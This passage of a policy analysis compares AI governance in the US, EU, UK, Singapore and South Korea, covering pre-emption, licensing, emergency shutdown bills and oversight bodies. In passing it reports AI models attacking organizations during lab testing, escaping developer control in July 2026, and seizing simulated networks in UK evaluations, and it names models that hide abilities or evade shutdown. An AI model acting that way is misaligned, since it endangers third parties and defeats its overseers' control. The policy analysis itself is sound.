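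### What Washington has proposed

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump later issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws, but such an order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to legislate. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for one national standard.

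Congress has since produced several proposals. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it combined a three-year freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block unsafe models.

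| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act on frontier models | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Due to start on 1 January 2027, with a lawsuit pending |
| White House framework (March) | A recommendation to Congress, with no legal force |
| House draft with a three-year freeze (June) | Not law |
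| Bills on frontier audits and emergency shutdown (July) | Not law |
| Senate draft with power to block models (September) | Not law |
| Federal AI task force (October) | Announced, but unable to create new duties for companies without a law |

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. It may help agencies share what they know, but it would be a poor substitute for a regulator.

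Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Tsebelis's theory is a reason to be cautious about that possibility, because Congress and the president will be further apart than before. However, Republicans did not pass a standard in the two years they held the presidency and both chambers. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority party already had a veto, and the 2025 vote showed that Republicans disagreed among themselves.

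### Should national law override the states?

The practical argument for pre-emption is that companies have to reconcile rules that overlap but differ. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law and California's regulations on automated decisions, which both start on the same day. Suppose software ranks job applicants and a recruiter chooses among them. Colorado's law applies if the ranking materially influences the result, while California's regulations don't apply if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to ignore it. California generally offers people an opt-out or a human appeal. Colorado has no opt-out but gives people a right to correct their data. California also exempts many small businesses that Colorado doesn't.

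A large bank can pay lawyers to work this out, but a firm with ten employees may stop using the software, even if it was fairer than the recruiter.

Supporters also make an argument about accountability. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a strict Californian rule can become the rule for people in Ohio, who can't vote out California's legislators. Frontier models raise questions of defence and foreign policy, which are federal responsibilities. Fifty states also can't each hire a good team to test these models.

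Opponents reply that Congress would replace working rules with very little. A national law would also be hard to fix. Congress took years to repair the Delaney clause after the problem was clear, whereas Colorado rewrote its AI law in two weeks. Different state rules produce evidence, and by 2028 researchers may be able to compare how often human reviewers overturn automated decisions in California and Colorado. Lobbyists would also have more to gain from influencing a single national rule, which might create the chokepoint that Ball fears.

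Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of national standard. A floor sets a minimum and lets states require more, while a ceiling prevents states from requiring more. Suppose five states require 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 safety tests, and Congress chooses two. A floor would raise the first two states to two tests and leave the others unchanged, while a ceiling would lower the last two states to two tests and leave the others unchanged.

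| National rule | Tests required in the five states | Tests on a model sold in all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| Floor of two | 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| Exactly two | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Freeze on state rules, with no national one | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The danger from the least careful state, often cited to defend pre-emption, is a good argument for a floor, or minimum standard. It doesn't support a ceiling on how strict states can be, because a ceiling restrains only the most careful states. The case for a ceiling has to rest on the cost of the extra tests, or on the possibility that the strictest state is wrong and everyone else has to live with its mistake.

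A national law could also assign some AI issues to the federal government and leave others to the states. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the June draft as pre-empting state laws on AI development. That would clearly pre-empt SB 53, but perhaps not most of Colorado's law, which is about how employers, lenders and others use AI. The division is sensible because testing frontier models takes rare expertise that isn't needed to judge a landlord's software. But three years is a long time to freeze state rules on development, and the freeze would be easier to defend if the federal audits had to be running before it began.

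### California takes Waymo off the freeway

On 5 November 2026 three driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes the DMV's spokesman as calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety".

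The department's authority ends at the state line, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as in Los Angeles and the San Francisco area (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Within days, Waymo also issued two federal safety recalls, one about closed freeway lanes and one about people directing traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

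The state agency issued its order six days after the incident, and the order had effects in three other states. The agency didn't need a new law because the legislature had already given it the power to issue and change permits. Waymo could hardly defend driving in Phoenix with a system that California had just called a hazard. The case shows how divided authority can spread a correction as well as an error. If only a national regulator had been able to act, and it had hesitated, no other agency could have stopped the cars.

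Counting from May, the mistake lasted almost six months, which makes this case less impressive. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May too, and the company had paused freeway rides, recalled its cars and resumed service later in the year. The DMV had also imposed earlier restrictions, which didn't work.

The order may also put some passengers at greater risk. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers do. If that held on freeways, a passenger who switched to a human driver would face more than five times the risk of such a crash. But a car can be much safer than a human driver for its passengers on average and still be more dangerous to a road worker standing behind a row of cones. The DMV has asked Waymo to show that its cars reliably recognize construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has set no date for a decision.

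Driverless taxis are easier to stop than most AI products because police can see them on public roads, they need permits, and the company controls every copy of the software. A state has none of these advantages when it objects to a model that anyone can download.

### Europe's single law

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few practices and places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or a visa. It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

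Enforcement is also split. If a company sells recruitment software in Spain, a Spanish authority normally checks it. If the software runs on a large language model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the company that built the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines. Fortune (2026) reports that it can also interview a company's staff and has set up a channel for whistleblowers. The maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3% of yearly sales, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than China's maximum of about $1.5 million.

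The EU AI Office is small for its work, which includes well over 100 responsibilities. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* cites a parliamentary answer from before August that put the staff at more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit. The European Commission's website gives "more than 125". Fortune reported at the end of July that another 38 people were joining, which would make about 180 if nobody left. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, several times the size of the safety unit. Money may not be the main obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blames the EU's bureaucracy.

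### A deadline Europe could not meet

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were also supposed to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to know how to comply were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which needed approval from the Parliament and the Council. They adopted it on 8 July 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

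Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This delays the first deadline by 16 months and the second, originally August 2027, by one year. Although it delayed these deadlines, the same regulation also banned some further uses of AI and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

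The EU's mistake was to fix a date in law for duties that depended on standards nobody had written yet. Changing the date then took about eight months, which is fairly quick for three institutions but slow compared with China, which revised its chatbot rules in three months. Companies that prepared early bore costs their competitors avoided. Anyone rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027 will have to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination. The delay is harder to justify because the standards may still not be ready by the new date.

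### The first test of the new powers

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its own models had attacked three organizations during testing. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the EU's AI rules.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Any case would open about five months after the disclosures. The Commission's powers started only in August, so it couldn't have moved as fast as California did against Waymo, but it still took about two months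 to send its first questions.

The companies also have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened while they were testing their models. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, Europe has the same gap as China, whose filing rules exclude models still in the laboratory.

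### Britain, Singapore and South Korea

The United Kingdom has a technically strong AI Security Institute and no general AI law. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated company network. Both took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

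The evaluation shows that these models have a new ability to carry out a long, difficult attack cheaply, but not how often they would succeed against a real company. Nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than the institute intended. A perfect record over a small number of runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in ten runs out of ten.

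Few governments could have produced this evidence, but the institute has no power to delay a release because of it. It tests models before release because developers let it. The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. If it had disagreed, it could have published its view and advised ministers. A Commons majority could give it more power in a single parliamentary session, but no government has yet done so.

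Singapore combines high capacity with mostly voluntary rules. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority publishes guidance, which it extended to AI agents in January 2026, and the government has backed a free testing kit called AI Verify. Singapore legislates when its leaders see a specific threat, as in 2024, when parliament banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. This light approach may suit a small country that wants to attract AI companies and couldn't change how they build their models. But the authority both develops and regulates the industry, the same combination that went wrong in Japan's nuclear ministry.

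South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending, and to take extra precautions with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A general law can therefore be much more lenient than a narrow one. The California agency that regulates Waymo has no general AI statute, but it took stronger action against one company in a week than South Korea's law would allow in a year.

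The Korean National Assembly also passed its AI law at an unlikely time, on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching the president for declaring martial law. The opposition controlled the Assembly, but the parties agreed on this subject while fighting over almost everything else.

### How they compare on the four tasks

| Government | Seeing | Deciding | Enforcing | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
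| US federal government | Mostly voluntary for frontier models | Slow: no general law | Strong where older laws apply, as with car recalls | Orders change quickly, statutes rarely |
| US states | Some required reports | Fast in several states | Strong against local services, weak against downloads | Fast in Colorado, before anyone had used the law |
| European Union | Can demand documents and access to models | Slow, but it passed a general law | Large fines, few staff, no completed case | Eight months to move a deadline |
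| United Kingdom | Excellent tests, with developers' consent | Could be fast, but no general law | Existing regulators only | Guidance is easy to revise |
| Singapore | Good tools, few required reports | Fast on narrow subjects | Light by choice | Guidance is easy to revise |
| South Korea | Some required disclosures | Passed a general law during a political crisis | Very small fines, suspended at first | Too early to judge |

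In the column on deciding, Britain, Singapore and China have the fewest people who could block a general AI law, yet none of them has one. The EU and South Korea passed one even though they needed agreement among rivals. Six or seven governments are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A government that can legislate at any time loses little by waiting, whereas politicians who seldom agree have to use the chance when it comes and write a broad law. This can go wrong, as it did when the EU missed its deadline.

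Technical capacity and legal power are also poorly matched. Britain can test what a frontier model can do but can't order its developer to change anything. The European Commission has that power but few people who could run such a test. Cooperation could fix some of this, since the Commission could use British results as a reason to demand documents. The United States has strong technical agencies and could make testing compulsory if Congress passed one of its draft bills.

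Of the governance tasks, governments everywhere are weakest at seeing what a model does while it is still inside the company. The public learned about the July escapes because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them, not because a regulator announced finding them. SB 53 comes closest to requiring companies to report this kind of information, but its definition of a loss of control might still have let both companies stay silent.

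## Which AI risks need central authority, and how can it be kept correctable?

How much central authority an AI risk calls for depends mostly on how the harm spreads. A bad rule on classroom software hurts the pupils it covers, while a stolen model can hurt anyone. The government can also cause harm itself, which makes model theft harder to deal with, because an official who can shut down a dangerous model within hours can also shut down a company that has displeased the president.

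### Harm that stays where the mistake is

If some schools let an AI tutor do too much of the pupils' work, the pupils learn less, but test results show it within a year or so and extra lessons can repair much of the damage. When one district lets the tutor give full answers and another allows only hints, officials can compare the two and copy whichever works better. A single national rule would end that comparison and prevent little harm, because bad tutoring in Ohio doesn't affect pupils in Oregon. The national government can still help by getting every district to record results the same way. Hiring tools are similar, except that rejected applicants seldom know why they failed, so employers also have to keep records that someone can check.

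The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would divide authority between the federal government and the states in roughly this way. It would stop states from making their own rules on what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, who audits the developers, and how they report incidents. States could still regulate how schools and employers use AI, protect children, and set conditions for their own AI purchases.

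### Harm that needs only one failure

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them and has enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each developer has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. Suppose also that better security would cut each developer's chance to 1%.

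| Who adopts the better security | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 23% |
| One developer | 19% |
| Three developers | 12% |
| All five | 5% |

Models that could help make a biological weapon, or that their developers might lose control of, call for a minimum standard that binds all developers, because even the most careful one can do very little about these risks alone. Somebody also has to be able to act quickly, since a new law is no use once copies of a model have spread.

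If two of the five developers are in a country that ignores the standard, a national authority can get only its own three developers to improve, which brings the risk down to 12%. Even perfect security at those three would leave the risk at almost 10%.

An international standard would deal with the other two, but Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, says one is hard to get. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential weights and training methods. The United Nations works by consensus and can't force either country to agree. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis. That is a guess, but the inspection problem would remain even if both governments wanted an agreement, because each would need to check that the other was keeping it.

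### Harm that comes from the government

The American company Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Department of War then tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, which the Asterisk magazine essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* calls retaliation. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) also think the government appears to be abusing its powers. But they point out that people might want officials to have these same powers in a real emergency, such as the power to cut a developer out of the defence supply chain or force it to change a model.

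Competition between developers protects the public less than it might seem to, because a department that one company refuses can go to another. The limits therefore have to bind the department itself. Winter and Bullock suggest a law that would let officials use only AI systems shown in tests to refuse illegal orders. This would require a legislature to pass the law, someone outside the department to run the tests, and a court to hear complaints. If one person controlled all three, the law would offer little protection.

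### Prepare first, restrict later

In their own plan, published in April 2026, Winter and Bullock focus on preparing governments to write good rules, and they advise against strict ones for now. They think that AI may bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody can predict what form those changes will take, and that a competent regulator takes years to build.

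Winter and Bullock want the federal government to collect confidential reports from developers, test models, help companies protect their weights, and hire more experts than it currently needs. It could also keep a reserve of specialists who work in private jobs but can be called on in an emergency. This would centralize information and expertise while leaving most decisions with companies and states. Winter and Bullock expect the federal government to take over the regulation of frontier models eventually, but they oppose blocking state laws before a federal replacement exists. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if it blocked state laws first, it might never pass a replacement or lift the block.

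The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. The burden on taxpayers could be much larger, because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit. They argue that the stakes are so high that a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This argument would justify nearly any programme with some chance of helping, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. Programmes would also compete for skilled people, who are scarcer than money.

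The case is stronger for rules that officials can adjust. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, although DeepSeek's example suggests that they may need to.

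The plan's main weakness is that dangerous models may arrive before the government is ready or agrees that they are dangerous. Officials may then understand the threat very well but have no power to stop it. Britain's AI Security Institute is already in that position. Winter and Bullock left out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They also rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, which offers little protection if the White House is abusing its power.

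Congress has taken up parts of the plan. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would put the government's AI testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Laws that can survive a president

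The Asterisk essay examines what happens when the executive branch doesn't cooperate. It argues that AI laws are brittle if they depend on a willing president, and compares good policy to an aircraft that can still land after losing an engine. Its example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in his first week, ending the reporting rule that Winter and Bullock admire.

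Voluntary agreements have the same weakness, because either side can abandon them. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety accord that leading AI executives signed with Trump on 29 September, weeks after he had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

The essay proposes writing duties into law and spreading the job of enforcing them. Congress would again have its own technical advisers, as it did from 1972 until it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lend experts to state attorneys general, most of whom don't have the staff to examine an AI product. This would centralize some expertise but let many people use it.

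The FTC now looks like a weaker choice. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the group Canary, notes that the Supreme Court has ended the protections that stopped presidents from removing agency officials at will. A hostile president could therefore replace the people running the network. Canary also finds the FRONTIER Act's ban on state rules brittle, because nothing in the bill links the ban to the federal duties that would replace those rules. If a court struck down the federal duties, the states would still be unable to act.

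The Asterisk essay acknowledges that spreading authority can delay good policies as well as bad ones. That delay is acceptable for supervising hiring tools or checking on a federal agency, but not when a stolen model is spreading and fifty attorneys general have to agree on a response. The essay's approach therefore needs to be combined with an emergency power.

### Should a national agency license frontier models?

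Under a licensing system, a developer would need an agency's approval before releasing a frontier model, as a drug company does for a new medicine. The closest American proposal is a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the bill also provides for recommendations on standards or licensing, with yearly updates. The bill would therefore start with mandatory testing and leave full licensing for later.

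Licensing would centralize the decision to release a model, while states could still regulate how people use it. The case for licensing is strongest when a developer wants to let anyone download the weights, because nobody can reverse that release.

It could cause long delays. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that after Congress tightened US drug law in 1962, critics repeatedly complained of a "drug lag" that kept useful treatments from patients. A slow AI regulator could likewise hold back a model that would have helped hospitals or found flaws in their software before attackers did. Winter and Bullock also doubt that officials can foresee which dangers to test for. They cite a 1992 US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

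The main weakness of a release licence is that it doesn't cover models used only inside the company. Suppose a review takes four months and a developer finishes a better model every four months. By the time the agency approves one model, the developer's staff are using the next. A training licence would close that gap, but officials would then have to judge a model that didn't exist yet.

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors instead of models. The largest developers, about five companies, would each have to hire a licensed auditor to assess how well they manage catastrophic risks. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give auditors a reason to be strict that Ball's private certifiers might lack. But developers would still choose their auditors,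 and the bill protects auditors from nearly all lawsuits. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

### One AGI project or several?

Merging the developers would centralize much more than licensing them would. Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted that the US government will take over the most advanced AI work in about 2027 or 2028, in a project like the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether a single project would be a good idea.

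A single American AI project would have no Western rivals to race against, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. But the gain may be modest, because regulation could also slow a race between companies, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's computing power could give the country a bigger lead and more time to pause at a dangerous stage. It could also prompt China to pool its own resources and speed up, while bureaucracy slowed the American project.

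It is also uncertain whether centralizing development would improve security. A single project would have fewer points of access to guard, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. In the earlier example of five developers with a 5% risk each, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 23%, so a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that.

Forethought's main worry about a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to notice if someone had given the project's AI a secret loyalty, and the public might get less access to advanced systems. Competing companies share their models because they need customers. The government could require a single project to share its models too, but it could also cancel that requirement.

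Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be worse than several, though it stresses how unsure it is. Much depends on the size of the other dangers. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50%, and who thinks each extra project adds another chance of a fatal mistake, could accept Forethought's account of power and still prefer one project.

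They also describe compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models almost as good as its best. Or several developers could keep working separately but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Under this form of licensing, more people outside government would understand the technology.

Neither compromise covers China. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that several governments would run together, but Forethought describes the series as work in progress and doesn't plan to continue most of it.

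### An off switch with an expiry date

Two House bills from July 2026 would let a cabinet member order a developer to stop. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* and *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* describe the second bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | Kill switch bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting others |
| Possible grounds | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, loss of control, or a model that hides abilities or evades shutdown |
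| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Generally, systems that used over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year |
| Maximum fine for disobeying | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue a provisional order immediately if there was no time to hear the developer first, but the secretary would have to tell Congress within three days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30. The provisional order would end after 45 days at most. The secretary could then replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and renew it as often as the evidence justified.

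The bill would also make this the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. An official who gave a different reason, such as a contract dispute, might still be able to restrict a model another way.

Courts could normally review a provisional order only after a final one had replaced it. If the secretary let the provisional order run out, the developer might never get an ordinary court to examine it, although the developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. The secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its main product, especially if the real reason for the order was political.

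American surveillance law has a better rule for emergencies. The attorney general can approve urgent foreign intelligence surveillance at once, but then has to apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI wouldn't delay the first order, but it might not restrain officials much, since the court has approved the great majority of the requests it has received.

Expiry dates don't delay the first order either, and their value depends on who can renew the order. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 ends each year unless the president renews it, and presidents did so for more than four decades. Congress had to renew several powers in the Patriot Act, the surveillance law it passed after the September 2001 attacks, and three lapsed in 2020 when the two chambers couldn't agree. The FRONTIER Act's orders are more like the Iran emergency, because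 the secretary alone could keep renewing them. Requiring Congress to approve a second renewal would be a much stronger check, but a deadlocked Congress might then let an order lapse while the model was still dangerous. A judge could decide faster and would be less likely to let an order lapse by accident.

### Who checks the people in charge?

The FRONTIER Act would put the new safety office in the Department of Commerce, whose main purpose is to help American business. China's railway ministry and Japan's former nuclear regulator had similar conflicts of interest. Canary adds that the commerce secretary would appoint the office's head, who would have no fixed term, and that the bill provides no money. An independent agency would be safer but slower to set up; Japan's new nuclear regulator opened 18 months after the Fukushima accident. Congress could avoid most of that delay by starting the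 office in Commerce and setting a date for it to become independent.

After an accident, a regulator may be reluctant to investigate its own mistakes. American aviation therefore has a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence but leaves rulemaking to the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress established the board by law, and it has lasted for about sixty years. *Congress moves at tech pace* contrasts it with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created in 2022 to do the same for computer security. The newer board produced a useful report on a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no power to compel evidence and no law protecting it. The government dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation into Chinese hacking of telephone companies.

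AI has no equivalent of the aviation board. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if it hurt nobody, so it would probably have covered the escapes of July 2026. But nobody would have the power to demand documents afterwards. An investigation into a serious crash often takes more than a year, which is slow if developers release new models every few months. The investigation needn't delay an emergency order, though, and investigators can publish urgent warnings before they finish.

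Employees may know about a danger long before any accident. California's SB 53 specifically protects employees whose job is to manage catastrophic risks, which leaves out many engineers who might notice one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would cover reports of a serious danger even if the company had broken no law, as a federal law already does for railway workers. If the Labor Department hadn't ruled on a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the worker could go to federal court. That is a long wait for someone who has lost a job, but regulators could act on the warning the same day. Companies would have to defend themselves against some unfounded claims and might lose some trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let employees send reports to the government but wouldn't stop their employers from firing them for it.

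Outsiders also need enough data to tell whether a regulator's decisions were right, as they could with Stockholm's toll but not with Singapore's. Some of that data would be dangerous to publish, so Winter and Bullock would make companies publish what is harmless and send the rest to the government in confidence. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach and lets state attorneys general ask for copies of certain reports, but it exempts the auditors' assessments from freedom of information requests. Removing secrets from a document takes time, but the delay matters little if the order is already in force. It is harder to find reviewers who can be trusted with the secret parts and don't work for the government or the developer.
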